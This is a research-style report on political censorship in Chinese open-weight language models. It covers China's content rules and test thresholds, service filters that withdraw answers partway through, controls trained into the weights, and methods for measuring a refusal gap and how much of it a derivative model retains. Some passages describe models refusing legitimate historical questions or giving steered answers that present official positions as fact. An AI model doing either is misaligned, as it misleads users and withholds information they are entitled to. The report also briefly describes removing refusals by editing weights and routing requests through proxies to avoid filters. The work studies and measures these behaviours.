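# Political Content Controls in Chinese Open-Weight Language Models and Whether They Survive Fine-Tuning

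## Open models, their derivatives and China's rules on model output

Chinese companies publish many of the world's most widely used open-weight language models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. The best-known families are Qwen, from the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, and DeepSeek, from the start-up of the same name. These models write code, translate and answer general questions much as American models do, but they often behave differently on subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive. When a user asks about the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, a Chinese model will often decline, change the subject or repeat the official position. The same model will tend to answer a question about the South Korean army's killing of protesters in Gwangju in May 1980 as it would any other question about history.

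Such reactions take several forms. A refusal openly declines the request. A deflection avoids it without openly declining, for example by proposing another topic. A steered answer looks like a full reply but presents an official position as fact or leaves out what contradicts it. In 2023, journalists found all three in the search company Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, which also sometimes ended the conversation.

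In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) put the same 300 politically sensitive questions, in Chinese, to 17 Chinese models and four versions of Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta. The Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7 per cent of the questions, and the Llama models on 5.8 per cent. These figures are rough because the answers were scored with a word list that counted phrases such as "As an AI language model" as hedging, so the totals include cautious openings as well as flat refusals. The questions also all dealt with China's political system, security, image and unity. The result therefore distinguishes Chinese models from Western ones, but it does not show how the Chinese models would have handled matching questions about other countries.

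### Weights, training and derivatives

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, in a fixed procedure that works out which word or word fragment is likely to come next in a text. The weights determine what the model writes. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) calls a model open-weight if its weights are free to download, use and modify, and notes that few developers also release their training data. Outsiders can therefore examine and change a Chinese open-weight model, but they usually cannot check what data its developer trained it on.

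Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and the developer adjusts the weights slightly after each prediction to make the actual next word more probable. The result is a base model, which writes fluently and has absorbed many facts but has no consistent way of answering, and may continue a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer trains it on example conversations and then usually rewards the kinds of answer that human raters or other models rate highly. At this stage, the developer can teach refusals by including sensitive questions with the desired replies. A developer can also intervene earlier, by leaving text about an event out of pretraining so that the model learns little about it.

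Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller and more selective set of examples. A hospital might use medical notes, while a Japanese start-up might use a large body of Japanese text. When the added text is large and general, developers call this continued pretraining. Medical examples do not directly train the model to change how it treats Xinjiang, so its earlier behaviour on that subject may well survive. But the same weights produce all of a model's behaviour, so training for one purpose can also change how the model behaves on other subjects. Only testing can show which happens in a given case.

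The question arises differently for three kinds of derivative. The most common is a model fine-tuned for another language or purpose by developers with no particular interest in Chinese politics. The Japanese company rinna released one of the earliest, nekomata-7b, in December 2023, four months after the release of the Qwen model it was based on. Ito and Takaguchi counted 19 such Japanese models from six companies by the end of July 2025, and tested a few for inherited controls.

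In distillation, by contrast, a developer trains one model (the student) on text generated by another (the teacher). DeepSeek did this with R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025. As Meinhardt and colleagues describe, it used R1's step-by-step reasoning to train smaller models built on Qwen and Meta's Llama. None of R1's weights went into the Llama versions, so any political tendencies they took from R1 came through the training text. A model with an American base can therefore acquire Chinese influences this way.

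The remaining derivatives come from people who object to the controls and try to remove them. They may fine-tune the model on frank answers to sensitive questions, or edit the weights directly to suppress its tendency to refuse. The question for these derivatives is whether the removal worked, and whether it removed steered answers as well as refusals.

### How far the models have spread

Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences allow broad use, modification and redistribution. Alibaba's licences for some of its earlier Qwen 2.5 models were more restrictive, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

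Qwen is now the largest family by most counts, though the counts measure different things. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, cited a company statement that Alibaba had released more than 460 models and that others had made over 300,000 derivatives from them. Rai placed the 3 billion downloads within the previous six months, which is probably a mistake, since *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a notice from China's trade-promotion council, CCPIT, gives 3 billion as the cumulative total across all platforms. For 2026 alone, the notice gives about 2.045 billion downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Ito and Takaguchi put the total for all of Alibaba's public models at 440 million at the end of July 2025.

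The number of derivatives is more informative about political content, and sources differ on it too. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, lists 151,448 Qwen derivatives on the site, about half the number Alibaba gives. That is 2.6 times the count for all of Meta's models. The Qwen count grew by about 40,000 in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 180 to 210 a day. Qwen is only part of the Chinese share. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63 per cent of the new derivatives that appeared on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models.

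Download and derivative counts are imprecise measures of influence. Downloads can overstate use, because one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times, or understate it, because a single copy can serve millions of people. The derivative counts also appear to include "quantized" builds, copies that store the same weights at lower numerical precision so that they run on cheaper machines. These builds have had no new training, so there is little reason to expect their political behaviour to change much. Even if a large share of the derivatives is excluded, tens of thousands of models whose makers started from Chinese weights remain.

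### The Interim Measures and their tests

China regulates what these models may write through rules on services, mainly the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4, which Ito and Takaguchi quote, obliges those who provide or use such services to adhere to "socialist core values". It bars output that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, damages the national image, encourages secession, or undermines unity and social stability. The same list includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information, where it overlaps with the safety policies of Western developers. Those policies have no counterpart to the clause on the national image, under which an accurate account of something the state did can count as a violation.

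*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) gives companies a way to check whether their models comply with Article 4, which provides none itself. Alibaba's cloud arm, Baidu and Huawei's cloud arm helped draft it for TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. A company that files a service with the authorities assesses itself against the requirements, or hires someone to do so, and submits the report. An appendix lists 31 risks, including eight classed as violations of core values, which closely follow Article 4, and nine that concern discrimination.

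For the refusal test, the company writes at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of those 17 risks. It draws at least 300 of them at random, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent. The company also writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer. These must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The company again draws at least 300, and the model may refuse at most 5 per cent of them.

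In a separate content test, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 covering all 31 risks. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of every listed risk.

To meet all these thresholds, a model has to treat questions differently according to how sensitive they are. It would exceed the limit on refusals if it refused everything about Chinese history, and it would fail the other two tests if it answered everything candidly. It passes if it declines the most sensitive questions and answers the rest in a way that no assessor would consider harmful to the nation's image. The scheme therefore rewards steered answers as well as refusals, which is a reason not to treat a low refusal rate as a sign that controls are absent.

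TC260 also set limits on training text. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or a supplier, the company must sample it, and may not collect from it if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The company samples again after collection, under the same limit. Even if a source passes, the company must filter out any harmful text it contains. A further clause excluded any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. Ito and Takaguchi take this to rule out Wikipedia.

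TC260's definition of "model-generated content", which matters a good deal for open weights, covers what the model itself puts out before any other processing. Because the content test applies to this unfiltered text, a company that relied entirely on a service filter (software around a hosted model that blocks inputs or outputs) would have trouble passing it. The document let companies explain and justify alternative measures with the same effect, so it put strong pressure on them to train the controls into the model but did not strictly require it.

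Companies write their own question banks, and little of that material is public. The China Electronics Standardization Institute and Fudan University gave a partial view in August 2024, when they released 2,100 sample questions, from which Ito and Takaguchi took their 300. One is about how a person could criticise the system without directly disparaging Communist Party leaders. The set does not name any present or past leaders or mention Tiananmen, and Ito and Takaguchi infer that it could not be enough on its own to train a compliant model. Firms also have commercial reasons to go further. In October 2023, iFlytek's share price fell by nearly 10 per cent in a day after users found its Spark 3.0 model calling Mao Zedong "narrow-minded".

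### The 2025 national standard

The 2024 document now has a successor with higher formal standing, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which carries the number GB/T 45654-2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese model developer, joined Alibaba's cloud arm among the drafters. The letters GB/T denote a recommended standard rather than a compulsory one, although its stated purpose includes supporting the filing of services with the authorities. Most of the tests carried over. The main differences are these:

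| Matter | TC260, 2024 | National standard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal thresholds (95 and 5 per cent) | In the main text, as requirements | Same figures, in an appendix "for reference" |
| Share of answers free of listed risks | At least 90 per cent | Same, in the main text |
| Harmful text in a training source | At most 5 per cent | Same |
| Information that China blocks | Barred from training | No such clause in the main text |
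| Another company's base model | Only one already filed with the authorities | No such clause in the main text |
| Languages of the test questions | Not specified | Every language the service supports |
| Models running on a user's device | Not covered | Keyword checks on the device, with regular updates |

The move to an appendix may do little to relax the rules in practice, because an assessor who follows the appendix still has to mark a model as non-compliant if it misses either refusal threshold. The main text also keeps the general duty to refuse "obviously extreme" questions and answer all others. Dropping the ban on blocked information could matter more, since it removes an explicit obstacle to training on foreign sources, though companies still have to filter what they collect. The language clause tightens the rules, because a developer whose Chinese service accepts English now has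 to test it in English. That gives the developer a reason to make the controls work in a language that foreign users share.

It is uncertain how strictly the authorities apply these rules. The translators of the 2025 standard, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, question whether the stricter measures can be enforced, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they release models.

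### Where the rules stop

The content rules bind services that companies offer to the public inside mainland China, so they do not apply to a person in Osaka or Berlin who downloads a model's weights. The drafting history supports this. According to PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the draft covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI to serve the public in China, while the final text dropped "develops" and narrowed the scope to those who serve the domestic public directly. The 2025 standard omits "within the People's Republic of China" from its definition of a service, but this probably changes little because the standard supports a filing system based on the Measures, whose scope is domestic.

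No clause in these rules requires a Chinese developer to put political controls into weights that it publishes for foreign use. The controls are there anyway, most likely because the developer has already trained one model to pass the domestic tests and would have to train and maintain another to give foreigners something different. The rules also do not require foreign developers to preserve the controls, and the licences allow their removal. The section on devices in the 2025 standard shows the limit of a regulator's reach, because it assumes that the provider activates the model through an official channel and pushes updates to it. Someone who has copied the weights to a private server has no such connection to the provider.

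### Beijing's policy on releasing weights

Whether China allows the weights to be released abroad is a separate policy question. The Chinese government has favoured open technology since at least its 2017 AI plan, and President Xi Jinping again called for encouraging "open source and openness" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading this as a settled commitment, because the same speech demanded security and controllability, and he thinks the government has not decided how to balance these aims. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead it to restrict open releases, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely, the most capable models need very expensive hardware, and the weights already contain some political controls when they are released. His argument implies that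 these controls make open release easier for Beijing to tolerate. He thinks the danger of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is more likely to prompt restrictions.

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, to China's list of export-controlled technologies. Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. A few days later, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV explained the plan and said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained rights to open-source and license their models overseas (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). The criteria concern data, sensitive uses and computing power. Models trained on what China classes as "core data" could not leave the country. Public comment on the proposal was to close on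 15 November.

The content rules apply to services within China, while the proposal would restrict what leaves the country. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), drawing on the same account, explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces without any export restriction, but transferring the technology or deploying it on servers abroad would be controlled. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke judged that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the supply, though it was not doing so.

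Developers have begun to make a similar distinction themselves. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk policy that requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy reaffirms open release, but DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones before deciding. Alibaba continues to publish weights, including some from its Qwen4 series, on the Qwen page on Hugging Face. Any later restriction would apply to new models, since neither the government nor a developer can recall the copies that people abroad already hold.

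## Filters in the service and controls in the weights

On a Chinese developer's own website or app, a service filter checks each question before the model receives it and each answer as the model generates it. The filter can block a question that the model would have answered, so a refusal in the app is weak evidence about the weights.

Companies have good reason to run a filter even after training a model to refuse. A language model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a question once and answer it the next time, and a company that has to satisfy the Chinese authorities needs something more dependable.

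### One question through a hosted chatbot

The most detailed account of these filters is *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference. In March 2025 the researchers tested five services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot AI's Kimi. A program typed each question into the service's website, and the researchers decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company's servers to compare what the servers sent with what the page displayed.

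Ablove and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Qwen about mass surveillance in China. The service first checks the input, and this question passed. If a question fails, the service stops processing it and shows the user an error or a stock reply, such as DeepSeek's "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else."

The service next decides whether to search the web. For this question it did, and the results included pages from Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and MIT Technology Review. Baidu-Chat can stop before any results arrive. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat can also stop after the results arrive, before the user sees any of the answer. Qwen has no block at this stage, so the model began to write.

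The server sends an answer to the browser in small pieces while the output check scans the text as the model produces it, so a user can see part of an answer before the check blocks it. Qwen's answer described a network of monitoring systems, then the detention of Muslims in Xinjiang, and had reached the cameras in Chinese cities when the check sent an error. The page then replaced the answer with a warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content". Fortune (2025) described the same effect in DeepSeek's chatbot, which displayed paragraphs on human rights violations against the Uyghurs and then replaced them with its stock message.

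Other services hide the block better. Doubao breaks off and says that it cannot answer, which looks like an ordinary reply apart from a brief pop-up. Baidu-Chat sends the browser a complete answer but displays only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. Even with DeepSeek's stock sentence, users cannot tell whether the filter stopped the question or the answer, and the researchers had to examine the network traffic to find out.

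An output block shows that training did not stop the model from answering, because the model must have written the text that the filter withdrew. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the withdrawn answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the model named Xi Jinping in a full reply, but the page showed only a warning. Controls in the weights may still have steered the content of a withdrawn answer.

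### How often the services block

Ablove and colleagues worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They asked each service all 240 versions five times, with web search on.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once (of 240) | Stage with the most blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output (79 per cent of its blocks) |
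| Kimi | 117 | Output (53 per cent) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output (62 per cent) |
| Qwen | 62 | Input (74 per cent) |
| Doubao | 14 | Input (89 per cent) |

These figures show how differently companies under the same rules run their filters. They do not show how often ordinary users meet a block, because the researchers chose questions likely to trigger one. Doubao's low count does not show that its answers were frank, because the study counted blocks and did not systematically score the answers that got through.

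Input blocks were almost perfectly consistent. If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at this stage, it did so in all five runs. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese, along with a question about "May 35th", a coded name for 4 June. Output blocks were erratic. Of the 349 questions that triggered one, only 29 did so in every run. This is probably because an input filter receives the same text each time, while an output filter receives the model's answer, which can vary. DeepSeek consistently blocked the question about China's leader, since almost any correct answer contains Xi's name.

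DeepSeek completed a web search for only about 15 per cent of the questions that passed its input check. It answered 22 per cent of those, compared with 88 per cent when it skipped the search. Foreign pages may have put sensitive wording into its answers, or DeepSeek may have searched mainly on the more sensitive questions. Qwen answered slightly more often after a search than without one.

These filters also apply to users outside China, even though China's content rules cover only domestic services. The team worked from the United States and found the same kinds of blocking in further checks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

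The models also refused some questions themselves. DeepSeek's service blocked 230 of its 1,200 attempts, and in another 36 the model wrote a short refusal beginning "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." The count of 36 probably understates how often the model would refuse, because the input filter blocked some of the most sensitive questions before they reached it. On all the services, a question that drew such a refusal did so in about three runs out of five. Steered answers also passed through the filters. When asked in Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his post as foreign minister, Qwen described a routine rotation of officials in one of five runs and reported the official announcement and the stories of an affair in the other four.

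The study is a snapshot of services that change often, and the companies may have altered their filters since.

### The same model by different routes

Programmers usually reach a hosted model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Developers can filter API traffic too, sometimes with odd results. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) put 2,967 questions about companies' annual reports to 20 models, eight of them from Chinese developers. Each request contained the question and five passages from the report. Of the Chinese models' 23,736 attempts, 18 (0.08 per cent) ended in a lasting refusal. None of the other models refused anything.

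Fifteen of the 18 refusals came from three DeepSeek models, which all refused the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai. The questions were about matters such as revenue growth, but the company's report quotes a speech by Xi, and DeepSeek's API returned the error "Content Exists Risk". The other three came from GLM 5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and included questions about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions business disruption from protests in Hong Kong. The evidence points to filters in the service, although Spörer describes them as content filters in Chinese open-weight models. The refusals arrived as API error codes, and three DeepSeek models with different weights failed on exactly the same questions.

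Moonshot's own API rejected 20 questions sent to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk", including six about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. Spörer then sent the same requests through NanoGPT, a proxy that passes them on to Moonshot's servers, and Kimi answered all 20. The model was the same, so the refusals must have come from something on the direct route. Three other Chinese models in the benchmark refused nothing, but Spörer had reached all of them through proxies, so their developers' own APIs may still refuse some requests. He concludes that researchers should attribute a refusal to the model and the access route together. A report that Kimi refused a question is therefore incomplete without the model version, the host and the route.

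A proxy does not always remove the filter. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts promoting 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, each in four wordings. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of these 200 prompts before Kimi K3 could respond, although the requests came through another intermediary, OpenRouter. The results are dated 26 July 2026, the day before Moonshot released K3's weights (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), so OpenRouter almost certainly could not have sent the requests to any other host.

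The benchmark counts the blocked prompts as refusals. K3 complied with 24 per cent of the China-critical prompts and 88 per cent of harmless political ones. If it had complied with all 55 blocked prompts, its compliance with China-critical prompts would have risen to about 52 per cent, so the visible block explains less than half of the gap between the two rates. The rest could come from K3's training or from filtering that left no error message. Quelle and colleagues say they cannot separate these two causes.

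The same uncertainty affects Qwen3-Max. It refused nothing in Spörer's financial test through OpenRouter, but *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports errors on sensitive questions about Taiwan, also sent through OpenRouter. The errors suggest that a filter blocks some questions before they reach the model. Outsiders cannot check what the model would have written, because Alibaba has not released its weights.

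### Running the weights alone

Researchers can remove the developer's filter from an experiment on an open-weight model, most cleanly by downloading the weights and running them on hardware they control, so that no request reaches the developer's servers. A small model needs one good graphics card, while the largest need a cluster. Willison gives the size of K3's weights as 1.56 terabytes. Researchers can rent the hardware, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did to test the capabilities of DeepSeek V4. CAISI then reproduced one of DeepSeek's published benchmark results to confirm that it had set the model up correctly, which is a sensible precaution for political tests too.

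The cheaper option is a third-party host that runs its own copy of the weights. This avoids the developer's filter, but the host may add its own filter or hidden instructions. Researchers also need to confirm that the host runs the model itself rather than forwarding requests to the developer.

The censorship that remains without the filter varies greatly from model to model. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1 and collected 10,030 English prompts that it censored but three American models did not treat as harmful. On these prompts, R1 skipped its usual step-by-step reasoning and gave a formulaic answer favourable to China in 97.3 per cent of cases. It refused the rest. Its refusal to answer a question about Tiananmen Square matched, word for word, the sentence that Ablove and colleagues recorded 36 times on DeepSeek's website,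 which supports their view that those refusals came from the model.

Naseh and colleagues gave the same prompts to two other models. DeepSeek-V3, hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud, censored 13.4 per cent of them. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 prompts when run from its weights, but was much stricter on Alibaba's own website, although the team gives no figure for the difference. Much of the censorship on the website therefore came from the service. The comparison exaggerates how much more R1 censors than the other two models, because the team kept only prompts that R1 had censored. The QwQ count also includes only clear refusals, so it would miss steered answers.

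Not every Alibaba model shares QwQ's result. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that the open-weight Qwen3-8B censored 74 per cent of a set of adversarial prompts on Chinese politics. Several Qwen models returned too many errors through the API for the researchers to use them, which suggests that the API has a further filter.

A model that rarely refuses can still repeat official narratives. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* describes an earlier CAISI evaluation in which DeepSeek-V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese answers to one set of questions. The American models did so in 2 to 3 per cent. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself, so the service filter cannot explain the difference.

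Early reports that DeepSeek was uncensored on a home computer may not apply to the full R1. That model is too large for a laptop, so many people who thought they were running it had downloaded one of its smaller distilled versions. Fortune found the censorship far less consistent in those versions. Their weights differ from R1's, so a frank answer from one of them does not show that R1 would answer the same way.

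### What can reach a derivative

A developer who fine-tunes a Chinese model starts from the weights, which do not include the filter, because that is separate software on the original company's servers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) likewise distinguishes restrictions in the serving software, which affect only the provider's own service, from restrictions in the weights, which carry over to every copy and fine-tune. A Japanese company that builds on Qwen therefore inherits whatever Alibaba trained into the model, but not the check that blocks a question about Tiananmen on Alibaba's website. Results from the hosted chatbots cannot show what such a company has inherited.

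Distillation is one other way a filter can influence a model, because the student trains on the teacher's text. If the developer generates that text from downloaded weights, the filter again plays no part. If the text comes from a hosted service, blocked questions may leave gaps in the training data, and a stock refusal like Doubao's could enter it as if the model had written it. The student would then learn to refuse from the filter's message in its training text, even though it never had the filter itself.

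## How political asymmetry is measured

To measure political asymmetry, researchers ask a model similar questions about China and about somewhere else, then compare the answers. Running the model's weights without the developer's filter ensures that any refusal comes from the model, but the reason may not be political. Some models decline many questions about violence, living politicians or disputed events, wherever those events took place. The comparison is meant to separate this general caution from political control.

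### Choosing and pairing the questions

A model's refusal rate depends largely on which questions it is asked. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) uses 145 questions drawn from three kinds of record: events that censors had suppressed on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole edition in 2015. None of these records depends on how language models behave, so the questions could not have been chosen because a model refuses them. DeepSeek's model refused about 36 per cent of the questions when asked in Chinese. The rate would be lower for political questions in general, because the list is weighted towards things the government suppresses. The Chinese models refused much less often on 30 topics that Pan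 and Xu classed as less sensitive.

A test of asymmetry also needs counterparts outside China. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Greg Frank wrote 32 prompts on eight sensitive topics and matched each with a prompt about another place. He paired Tiananmen with the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio, Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent, and Tibet with Western Sahara. Each topic has four wordings, from neutral to provocative, and each counterpart is worded just as strongly. A model that declines all hostile wording should therefore respond the same way to both prompts in a pair. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 prompts neutrally, which suggests that the wording alone does not force a refusal.

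Historical counterparts are never exact. For example, soldiers killed four students at Kent State but hundreds of people or more around Tiananmen. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, the source of the term "referent gap", uses more closely matched prompts that differ only in the city names and the word for the government, with a third version set in a fictional place. This works for a request to help organise a petition, but not for a question about what happened in Beijing in June 1989, because changing the place would make it a different question.

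Frank left three of his 32 pairs out of some comparisons because no Chinese model had censored only the Chinese side. Dropping pairs that show no gap raises the average gap slightly. If a model refuses ten more Chinese prompts than matched ones, its gap is 31 percentage points over 32 pairs but 34 over 29.

### The referent gap

The referent gap is the difference between a model's results on the two sides:

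G = r(China) − r(matched)

Here r is the share of prompts that the model refuses, or its average slant score if the researcher is studying steered answers.

Suppose two models each receive 20 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair about China and a matched one that isn't. Model A refuses 9 of the China prompts and 1 of the matched ones, so its gap is 45 − 5 = 40 percentage points. Model B refuses 9 of the China prompts and 8 of the matched ones, so its gap is 45 − 40 = 5 points. The models refuse the same number of China prompts, but the 35-point difference between their gaps shows how much more A's refusals depend on the subject being China.

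General caution doesn't affect G because it raises both refusal rates by the same amount. If a model refuses a share g of all prompts and a further share s of those about China, then r(China) = g + s and r(matched) = g, so G = r(China) − r(matched) = s.

The cancellation is less complete in very cautious models, because political control adds no refusal where general caution has already caused one. Suppose that political control affects half of all Chinese prompts, regardless of whether general caution would have stopped them. If general caution stops 10 per cent of prompts, the gap is 45 points. If it stops 60 per cent, the gap is 20 points, although the political control is the same. The gap is therefore hard to interpret without the two refusal rates used to calculate it.

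In their test of social media posts, Quelle and colleagues compared the 50 claims critical of China with 50 uncontroversial ones, such as that France hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, complied with 55 per cent of the China-critical prompts and 70 per cent of the uncontroversial ones, a gap of 15 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro complied with 41 per cent and 96 per cent, a gap of 55 points. The China-critical prompts alone would have shown a difference of only 14 points between the models. Haiku's compliance with the uncontroversial prompts was lower partly because it added advice about journalistic ethics that the judge model counted as weakening the claim.

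The two sets of claims in this test differ in more than country, since one is critical and the other is not. That may be why five OpenAI models also show gaps, of 12 to 18 points. Subtracting a comparison model's gap removes some of this effect, but the result depends on the model chosen, so it is safer to use several. V4 Pro's gap is 37 points larger than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 69 points larger than that of Claude Opus 5, whose gap is −14 because it complied more often with the China-critical prompts than with the uncontroversial ones.

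### The share that a derivative keeps

For a derivative, the main question is how much of its parent's extra refusal remains. A simple measure is:

retained share = (d − c) / (p − c)

Here p is the parent's refusal rate on Chinese prompts, d is the derivative's, and c is an unrelated control model's. The formula was devised for this report and is not an established measure. If the parent refuses 60 per cent, the derivative 38 per cent and the control 5 per cent, the parent is 55 points above the control and the derivative is 33 points above it, so the derivative keeps 60 per cent of the parent's excess. A share of zero means the derivative refuses no more than the control.

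The same formula works with gaps instead of rates, and gaps are better if fine-tuning has changed the model's general caution. Suppose the parent and the control each refuse 5 per cent of matched prompts, while the derivative now refuses 20 per cent. The gaps are then 55 points for the parent, 18 for the derivative and zero for the control. The retained share falls from 60 to 33 per cent because much of the apparent inherited political control was a general increase in caution.

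The measure becomes unstable when the parent's refusal rate is only slightly higher than the control's. If the rates are 12 and 5 per cent, the gap is 7 points, so one changed answer in 100 moves the derivative's retained share by about 14 points. Refusal counts don't include steered answers, which need a separate calculation.

### How many questions are enough

Frank tested 46 models from 28 developers, first with 8 pairs of prompts and then with 32. The small test suggested large gaps in 14 models, including some from outside China. Most of these shrank or vanished in the larger test, and one gap changed direction:

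| Model | Gap with 8 pairs (points) | Gap with 32 pairs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 88 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3 (0324 version) | 75 | −3 |
| MiniMax | 61 | 0 |
| Baidu's ERNIE | −50 | 74 |

Eight of the 46 models returned too many errors to be usable. Twenty-nine of the other 38 had gaps within 10 points of zero. ERNIE and Qwen3-8B had the largest gaps, at 74 points each. Amazon's Nova had the only large gap among the Western models, at 38 points. Frank reached the models through OpenRouter, so these figures describe each model together with its host. The gaps also seem to reflect more than open refusals, because Qwen3-8B refused only 12.5 per cent of the English prompts about China in a separate test he ran.

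The standard error indicates how much a result would typically vary if the researcher drew a different set of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas. For a rate r measured on n questions, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). For the difference between two independent rates, it is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The standard error of the difference is largest when both rates are 50 per cent. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either side of the result.

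This formula fails when a small sample gives an extreme result. If a model refuses none of 8 prompts, the standard error comes out as zero, as if the true rate were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, including the Wilson interval, which still gives a sensible range at 0 or 100 per cent. Applied to tests of four sizes, the two methods give:

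| Pairs | Change in gap from one changed answer | Largest standard error of the gap | 95 per cent Wilson interval for a model that refuses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5 points | 25 points | 0 to 32 per cent |
| 32 | 3.1 points | 12.5 points | 0 to 11 per cent |
| 100 | 1 point | 7.1 points | 0 to 4 per cent |
| 400 | 0.25 points | 3.5 points | 0 to 1 per cent |

Frank attributes the early results to noise. His warning about small tests is sound, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the largest swings. Kimi K2's gap fell by 79 points, while the standard error of the difference between the two tests is at most about 28 points. ERNIE's reversal could not have happened if Frank had only added 24 new pairs to the original results. Even if ERNIE had censored only the Chinese side of every new pair, the original 8 pairs would have limited its gap to 62.5 points. Some of the prompts,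 the answers or the scoring must have changed between the two tests.

Even 32 pairs may provide less information than 32 unrelated pairs would, because Frank's prompts cover only eight topics in four wordings each. Miller advises analysts to allow for related questions, and found that doing so tripled the standard error on one reading test. If a model treats all four wordings of a topic alike, Frank's 32 pairs provide no more information than 8 would, and the largest standard error returns to 25 points. Researchers can therefore reduce the error more by adding topics than by adding wordings of the same topics.

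A parent model and its derivative tend to refuse the same prompts, which allows a more precise comparison between them. Miller recommends calculating the difference question by question, which removes the variation they share. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the standard error of the difference by about 30 per cent.

Even so, estimating the retained share requires a large sample. In the example above, with rates of 60, 38 and 5 per cent, 100 prompts would give a standard error of about 10 points if the three rates varied independently. The true retained share could plausibly lie between 40 and 80 per cent. With 32 prompts, the range would be roughly 25 to 95 per cent, which is too wide to distinguish a derivative that has lost most of the control from one that has kept nearly all of it.

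### Asking the same question repeatedly

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a single answer may mislead. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small models, two of them from the Qwen family. Larsen ran each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is). Depending on the model, the response to 18 to 28 per cent of the requests changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full help.

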